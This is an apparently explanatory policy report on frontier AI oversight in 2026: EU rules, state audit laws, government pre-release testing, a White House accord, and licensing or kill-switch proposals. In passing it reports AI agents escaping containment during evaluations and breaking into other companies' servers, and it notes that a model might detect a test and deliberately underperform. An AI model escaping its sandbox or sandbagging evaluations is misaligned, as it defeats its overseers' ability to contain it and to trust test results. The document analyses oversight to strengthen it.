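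The argument is much weaker if Larch is testing an entirely new model. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Larch would have been trying to keep the agent inside, even though it reached another company's servers. If Larch later released the model, the Commission could ask how the company had handled risks during development, but only after the event. The Commission might never get the chance if Larch kept the model for its own research.

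OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. OpenAI's duties had applied since the previous August, but the company could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had the power to fine.

The EU could settle most of this with a small amendment that applies the duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting to any model above the threshold that a company trains or uses in the EU, or intends to sell there. Companies would correctly object that this regulates research, but laboratories that work with dangerous viruses also have to contain them, whether or not they ever sell a vaccine.

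### Objections to the Code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". That month, executives at more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Google signed the Code but warned that parts of it could slow approvals, expose trade secrets or depart from EU copyright law.

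Some of this criticism is fair. The Act does not mention tiers, 20-day public calls or reports every six months, so a developer that treats the Code as compulsory has more to do than legislators voted for. The drafters answered that the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and that they had made it proportionate by reducing the work for safer models and smaller companies. The Act's preamble already refers to independent external testing where appropriate, so the Code did not introduce that idea. The AI Office receives the full reports in confidence, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

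Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept because it refused to sign the Code. It still has to assess and reduce systemic risks if it has a model above the threshold. Without the Code, it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has said that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. A developer that signs knows what the regulator expects, though signing does not guarantee compliance, because only formal European technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance.

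A voluntary code also benefits the EU because experts can revise it without reopening the Act, which took more than three years to pass. The Act's duties remain binding, so a developer that rejects the Code's methods must still assess risk.

A more serious weakness is that Larch still decides what level of risk is acceptable, as it does under SB 53. But it has to defend that choice to people who can read the whole report and test the model, which is an improvement. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so if Larch accepts a 1% chance that Larch-4 helps someone start an epidemic, the AI Office would have to argue that 1% is too high, probably without an agreed method for estimating the number. OpenAI had signed the Code almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so signing doesn't ensure that a company can contain its agents, although the Code carried no penalties during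 that year.

The Code covers a wide range of risks. The EU's definition of systemic risk, unlike SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It includes serious effects on fundamental rights or society, provided they arise from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. It could therefore easily cover a model that manipulated millions of voters without injuring anyone, which SB 53's definition probably wouldn't. But tests for large-scale manipulation or damage to democracy are much less developed than tests for hacking, and a report that covers every social problem may contain little detail on any of them.

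The first requests suggest that the AI Office is concentrating on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She said it could start with cyber risks, but that the lack of a visible warning was no reason to neglect biological risks or loss of control.

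## Independent audits of developers

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both rely on documents that Larch writes about itself. The AI Office can demand the evidence behind them, but California mostly has to trust Larch until something goes wrong. An independent auditor, an outside body that checks a developer's practices or claims, could tell the state whether the documents are accurate. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire one. No other US state has this requirement yet.

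### What an auditor can check

Suppose Larch promises in its framework that two outside teams will try to defeat Larch-4's safeguards before release, and states in its transparency report that the model gives a novice little help in making a pathogen. An auditor could investigate whether both teams did their work, whether Larch's tests justify the statement about novices, or whether Larch-4 is safe enough to release.

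| Question | Access | Skills | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Larch follow its framework? | Contracts, test logs, interviews with staff | Auditing and compliance | The framework itself |
| Do the tests support Larch's claims? | Raw test results and the model, including a version without safeguards | Machine learning and, here, virology | Accepted testing methods, which are still immature |
| Is the model safe enough? | All of the above, plus security and plans for internal use | The same, plus risk analysis | A limit on acceptable risk |

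An honest auditor who checks only compliance has to give Larch a clean report even if the framework accepts a very high risk.

Checking the tests is harder, because weak testing makes a model look safe. Larch's testers might have given Larch-4 ten minutes for a task that needs ten hours, or tested a version that refuses to discuss viruses. The resulting low score would look just like a real lack of ability, so the auditor has to read the transcripts and repeat some of the tests.

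Whether Larch-4 is safe enough depends on how much risk the public should bear. Virologists and engineers can estimate the risk, but a legislature or regulator has to set the limit.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for audits that focus on the developer's claims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a California audit bill, quotes it at length. Under the proposal, an evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. The developer generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

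### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company qualifies as large. Larch already counts as large, so it will need an auditor from 1 January 2028.

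The audit mainly covers compliance. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the bill that Illinois legislators passed, the auditor must report whether Larch has "substantially complied" with the Act, including the requirement that Larch follow its own framework. The report must explain any material deviations and assess Larch's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

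Larch must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, but the public gets only a "high-level summary", which Larch must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Larch still chooses and pays its auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

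The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that the bill required infrastructure that doesn't exist, on an unrealistic timetable. This objection is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities than for checks of compliance. An experienced auditor could already establish whether Larch hired two outside teams.

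The first auditors may have little to examine, though. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. An auditor who arrives that month could check whether the framework covers the required topics, but not whether Larch has followed it for a year.

### Why California dropped audits, and what changed

California's legislature has considered mandatory audits several times. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the vetoed SB 1047 included annual third-party audits. An early version of SB 53 would have sent annual audit results to the attorney general. Legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and healthcare AI. By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

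The Assembly committee suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct audits and what standards they should follow. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had written that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional certification, owe a duty of confidentiality and face consequences for misconduct.

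Those were reasonable demands. But when Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a state commission to set standards in SB 813, TechNet, one of the three groups, opposed it, saying California's standards might conflict with other states'. The Chamber opposed the bill unless legislators changed it, arguing that seven commissioners could not master every field that uses AI. Legislators replaced the commission with a state agency that consults working groups and draws on existing standards.

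Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They must be free of the developer's control, and they may charge market rates as long as their fees don't depend on the result. They must also report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding. The agency can suspend or remove them for misconduct, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

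Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but doing so could help them in a lawsuit over harm from AI, where the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A developer sued for negligence could present the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could reply that the auditor never tested the ability that caused the harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of this scheme that was much more generous to developers, giving them civil immunity if a private body had certified their models. That would have been dangerous, because a developer could have escaped liability by finding one lenient certifier, leaving its victims to bear the losses.

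The June 2026 version of SB 813 also called for these organisations to verify that a model had reached an "appropriate" level of risk. The enacted law requires only that they have expertise in assessing risks and choosing ways to measure them, so it doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates auditors more broadly. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not take on a client if a financial or personal connection would probably impair their independence. They also may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) puts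 the cost of a 2025 version of the scheme at an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could ask a developer for a job as soon as the work is finished. The change is defensible, because so few people understand frontier models that a year's ban might discourage some of them from auditing. But the hope of a well-paid job could influence an auditor as much as a fee could.

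Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom began to consider making audits compulsory. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) notes that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and required the agency to complete an early part of its work on the auditor register by December 2027. It also called for recommendations on placing auditors inside the large developers and on having outsiders verify their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

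In 2024, Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of outside testing, but thought industry, government and academics needed to experiment first. But by June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing and auditing. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

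The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An auditor would have much more to do than in Illinois's annual audit, because they would have to judge Larch by rules that Larch did not write and start before the model was finished.

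### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers. Every frontier developer would have to assess its models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them.

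The bill would also replace SB 53's revenue test with a spending test, under which a developer counts as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A laboratory that spends this much would therefore get a resident evaluator even if it had no products on sale. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, matching the EU's, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

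AB 1 would also fix much of what is weak in SB 53's incident reporting. Developers would have 24 hours to report losses of control like those they disclosed over the summer, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Bonta's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring the bill, and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, so it has a better chance than most. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign it. Unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat it as urgent, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, the same month as the Illinois audits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws on model development for three years, which could block the California bill. But the pair have also introduced a federal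 audit requirement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### How audits fail

A case from product certification shows how outside audits can fail. European law required the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have an outside body certify its quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice, but never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before inspections.

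French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants. A court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, said PIP had deceived it too. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeals court found it negligent in 2021. A 2017 EU regulation now requires certifiers to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

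TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's procedures, but patients understandably took the certificate to mean that the implants were safe. A published summary saying that Larch has "substantially complied" with the Illinois Act could easily mislead people in the same way.

Larch's auditor would also have a financial reason to be lenient. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from Larch and expects to keep the contract for ten years. It finds a serious problem. If it reports the problem, Larch will hire someone else. If it stays quiet, there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out, which would cost it $40 million in penalties and lost business. Staying quiet pays if:

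value of keeping the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

$20 million > 5% × $40 million = $2 million

A developer that can choose its auditor will tend to prefer one that causes it less trouble, even though most auditors have a conscience and many evaluators chose this work because AI worries them.

Even an honest auditor may not get enough access. The Illinois Act entitles auditors to "reasonably necessary" materials, and Larch could argue that a compliance audit does not require a version of Larch-4 without safeguards. Larch would have a legitimate reason to be careful, since any outsider with access to an unreleased model could leak it. Developers can also limit what auditors see in less obvious ways, such as answering questions slowly or offering only a few days with the model.

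Models also change too often for annual audits to keep up. Suppose an auditor finishes its report on Larch in March. Larch retrains Larch-4 in May, connects it to new tools in June and starts using Larch-5 internally in July. The report's conclusions about Larch's management may still be sound, but its test results are for a version of Larch-4 that has since been replaced.

Auditors are in short supply, but the shortage is easy to exaggerate. Only a handful of companies are likely to need an Illinois audit, so the state could manage with a few good teams. Finding enough people would be much harder if each team had to cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and stay on site all year.

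### Comparing the remedies

The state could choose the auditor, pay it from a common fund, make it liable for bad work or place it inside the company. The table below shows how the first three would change the auditor's incentives in the example, assuming the auditor is worth $50 million unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Gain from staying quiet | Expected cost | Does staying quiet pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
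| Larch chooses and pays the auditor | $20 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A common fund pays, but Larch chooses | $20 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The state assigns the auditor | About zero | $2 million | No |
| The auditor is liable for $500 million | $20 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| The same, but the auditor can pay in full | $20 million | $25 million | No |

Having the state assign auditors does the most to keep them independent, because a developer can no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. This works only if the developer cannot get an auditor replaced by complaining to officials, and if those officials can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

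Paying auditors from a common fund, which Anthropic's proposal suggests as one option, does little if developers still choose their auditors. The fund is more useful when auditors are assigned, because it prevents a developer from withholding payment or haggling over the fee. It could also support small non-profit evaluators between audits.

What an auditor can pay limits its liability, as it does for developers. The groups with the most technical knowledge may be small, and a $500 million claim would bankrupt them. Large accounting firms could pay more, but they would have to hire technical experts and might also want to sell developers other services. Fear of lawsuits could make both write vague reports. Modest penalties for dishonesty and removal from the register seem more sensible than making auditors pay for a catastrophe.

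An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports combining several of these changes. Each factory there normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to state falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

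The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to know how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to check than catastrophic risk, because a second inspector can take another reading from the same chimney. A state could similarly recheck whether Larch hired two outside teams, but it would have a harder time rechecking an estimate that Larch-4 has a 1% chance of helping to start an epidemic.

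Resident auditors mainly solve the problems of access and timing. An evaluator who works at Larch all year can see a new version before employees start using it, attend safety meetings and notice when a test has been quietly dropped. The risk is that residents come to think like the staff they work with every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one nuclear power plant, normally to seven years. A much shorter limit would make sense at an AI company, where the work changes faster and an evaluator might hope to be hired.

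AB 1's use of assigned, on-site evaluators therefore looks better than Illinois's annual audit for checking internal use and claims about dangerous capabilities. It would be more intrusive and probably more expensive, but a company that spends over $100 million a year on frontier research can afford a few evaluators. They would still need a standard for deciding when a risk is too high, so the November recommendation that the state set one matters as much as the evaluators.

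## Government testing before release and voluntary accords

An independent auditor can check whether Larch tested its model properly, but few auditors have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether an answer about a nerve agent or a nuclear weapon is dangerous. Some government scientists have that knowledge. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release, and AISI does the same in Britain. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model, so both depend on agreements.

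### How a government tests a model

Suppose Larch agrees to let CAISI test Larch-4 a month before launch. Larch would probably keep the weights on its own servers and give the testers access to both the version it plans to sell and a helpful-only version that complies with any request. The testers would use the helpful-only version to learn what Larch-4 can do and the commercial version to learn how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

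The cheapest tests are sets of questions, with the model's answers marked against experts' answers. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network. In the slowest tests, researchers ask novices to carry out a laboratory task, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their results. Recruiting and supervising the novices can take months, so testers with only 30 days would usually have to rely on the other methods.

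The results go to Larch and to the government. The public learns only what Larch puts in its system card or what the testers decide to publish.

Some problems found in testing can be fixed quickly. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser. Together they could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A dangerous ability is harder to deal with, because the skill that lets Larch-4 break into a network also helps the network's owner find weaknesses and repair them. Larch could strengthen its safeguards, sell to fewer customers or delay the launch, but CAISI cannot order it to do any of these.

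### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to American government testing in August 2024. Such testing became much more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for public release. It gave the model only to trusted partners, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools, and later extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

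No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the episode worried an administration that had mostly opposed AI regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, quotes National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett. He said the White House was studying an order under which future models with major security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". On 5 May the administration announced new CAISI testing agreements, according to the accounting firm EY. CSIS lists the new participants as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

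President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but cancelled because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts asked for 90 days of early access to models (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*), but the version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

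That order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tests models only for hacking ability. It requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

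Suppose Larch takes part. While Larch-4 is still in development, Larch can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, Larch gives officials access under rules that protect its trade secrets. Larch and the government also choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these partners, although press reports mostly described them as a period before general release. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. The 30 days are also a maximum, so Larch could offer just two days.

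The order doesn't say what should happen if Larch-4 turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking, but it creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can coordinate their searches for software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. This makes sense for hacking, because defenders can use the model too. A clearinghouse would help much less with a model that could design a pathogen, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days.

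The agencies had 60 days to design the testing framework. In early August they were about to show a draft to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House had not yet published how companies would submit their models, how officials would test them or what might follow. Developers cannot easily train a model to do well on a classified benchmark, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

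### AISI's test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of testing two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off. The test used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network for practising hacking. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in.

Both models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

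The attack was easier because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. It also gives other organisations good reason to improve their defences now, and OpenAI good reason to protect the models' weights. It does not show that either model could break into a bank whose security staff were watching for intruders, or that an ordinary customer could get past OpenAI's safeguards. It also cannot settle whether OpenAI should sell the models, because that depends partly on how much they help defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when AISI published the result.

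A failed attack would have been much weaker evidence. Suppose Larch-4 has a 3% chance of breaking into a certain network on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. AISI tests it 20 times, and later a criminal tries 100 times:

chance that all 20 tests fail = 0.97^20 ≈ 54%

chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds = 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

AISI would probably see no successes, but the criminal would almost certainly get in with about 100 attempts, which would cost about $17,000 at $168 each. A model can also fail at a test task because the testing was weak, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. So a test can give officials a strong reason to worry about a model, but a reassuring result should not count as proof that the model is safe to release.

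### Releasing a model over the government's objection

Formally, Larch can ignore whatever the testers find. The June order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and Congress has not created one.

But the White House has other ways to apply pressure. In June it used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, the public version of Mythos. It also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as SiliconANGLE reports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". The order is "voluntary on paper", according to TechTarget, but taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies that work with federal agencies.

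Hashim and colleagues go further, writing that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. In the earlier *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating because it would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. His comparison implies that the government already has some power to stop a release.

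Government pressure to delay a release seems likely to work on some companies but not others. Larch wants foreign customers, so it would probably wait if the White House asked it to. A small laboratory with no government contracts could publish a model's weights overnight, and no later pressure could bring them back. There seems to be no public case of an American developer releasing a frontier model after officials told it not to, so it is hard to know how far the government would go.

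The current practice also lacks most of what makes an approval system workable. Larch has to guess what it must prove, how long officials can take and where it can appeal.

### The September accord

The June order mainly concerns the weeks before release. But the break-ins companies disclosed over the summer happened during the companies' own tests, which an official who arrives a month before launch might never see. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers more of the development process.

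"Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he signed a separate executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). That order makes it the federal government's preferred name for the technology, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

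The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
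- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models", although the accord relies on outside auditors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described the accord as a start, but Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished", as Basu (2026) puts it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

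A White House task force on AI, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

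These dates make the accord easier to check, but a company could meet them without doing much. It could hire a lenient auditor on 31 December and give it no work until the summer, because the companies set no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company also writes its own internal standards, much as it writes its own safety framework under SB 53.

The accord and CAISI's agreements cover different companies. This table combines the CAISI agreements that CSIS lists, up to June 2026, with the accord's signatories:

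| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not listed | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not listed | Yes |
| Amazon | Not listed | No |

The gaps may not matter much while the companies that haven't joined are behind the frontier, but nothing requires them to join if they catch up. The accord also doesn't bind any of the Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight models.

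### The case for and against voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. CAISI announced agreements with three more developers about a month after Anthropic revealed Mythos, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. Officials can also change a voluntary test as soon as they learn that it misses something important.

Developers may also be more candid. Larch risks less by showing its worst results to scientists who cannot fine it than by showing them to an attorney general. This benefit would shrink if CAISI passed the results to agencies that could punish Larch, and a company that wanted to hide a problem could still decline to take part.

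Government testers can also contribute knowledge that companies are not allowed to have. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic said the filter was 96% accurate in early tests. A private auditor would have struggled to help, because much of the relevant information is classified.

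Companies' record on earlier promises is less encouraging. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as outside testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public had no way to tell.

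Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord provides none of these directly, but it might still have some legal effect. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, a state attorney general could sue it for deceiving the public, much as Bonta has sued OpenAI over its promises about safety.

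Testers have to withhold some of what they find, because publishing every detail of a successful attack would help criminals. But AISI published its results, the main conditions of its test and even its own setup error. CAISI and the NSA could publish similar summaries without revealing the classified benchmark. If they don't, neither Congress nor the public can judge whether the tests work or whether officials respond sensibly to bad results.

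The White House's discretion also leaves room for political favouritism. A place on the list of trusted partners is valuable, because a bank that gets Larch-4 a month before its competitors can repair its systems first. The June order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond promoting secure innovation and protecting infrastructure. Companies also have reason to fear offending the government. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about testing, but it may make it harder for a developer to refuse an informal request to delay a model, even an unreasonable one. The developer would also struggle to challenge the request in court, because complying was officially voluntary.

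## Licences and powers to block a model

Under a licensing law, formal decisions would replace informal requests to delay a model. A company could not train, use or release a model until an authority approved it. An emergency power would instead let a company go ahead unless officials ordered it to stop.

### Approval before training

If Larch needed a licence to train Larch-4, it could not submit test results, because the model would not exist yet. It could show how it will protect the weights, when it will pause the run for testing and how its sandbox will contain agents. It could also forecast Larch-4's abilities from its training compute, but such forecasts are unreliable for particular skills such as hacking. The agency would mostly be judging the company. A sensible standard would require precautions adequate for the most capable model the run might produce.

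The agency would also need a deadline for its reviews, because Larch books its chips in advance and would pay for them while it waited. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a 30-day review would cost Larch $144 million unless it applied early or found other work for the chips.

If the agency wrongly approves a training run, it can still catch the problem in a later test, provided nobody steals the weights first, but a wrong refusal is hard to discover because nobody learns what the model could have done. This is a good reason to check only security and containment before training, and to leave harder judgements until there is a model to test. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three main federal bills of December 2026, none requires a licence to start training. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let CAISI limit the growth of a model's capabilities.

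### Approval before internal use or release

Once Larch has trained the model, it can submit test results, a description of its safeguards and outside evaluators' findings. The agency can check all of this by running Larch-4 itself. The law could require approval before Larch's own staff use the model, or only before customers do. Approval before internal use would cover a model that Larch keeps for its own research. But it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents escaped during an evaluation. A licensing law that exempts testing therefore needs separate rules for containing models during tests.

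Choosing a standard for approval is hard. A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, is simple to write down, but nobody can measure a chance that small. The agency could instead require Larch-4 to be no more dangerous than models already on sale, but this would accept whatever dangers those models brought. Or it could weigh benefits against risks, which would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

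The law must also say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. In a critique of one proposal for compulsory CAISI testing, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that developers could release it if CAISI did not finish in time. An understaffed agency would then approve dangerous models by default. If Larch had to wait for an answer instead, the staff shortage would delay harmless models.

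Here is an illustrative example of what a review might be worth, again with invented numbers:

expected benefit = chance the model is dangerous × chance the review catches it × harm prevented

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that releasing Larch-4 would lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and a review has a 50% chance of preventing it. The review's expected benefit is $2.5 billion. If it takes two months and each month of delay costs Larch and its customers $1 billion, the review is just worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the benefit falls to $500 million and the review does more harm than good. Competent experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 0.5% or 0.1%.

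### Emergency orders

Under an emergency power, the government has to justify stopping a model. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

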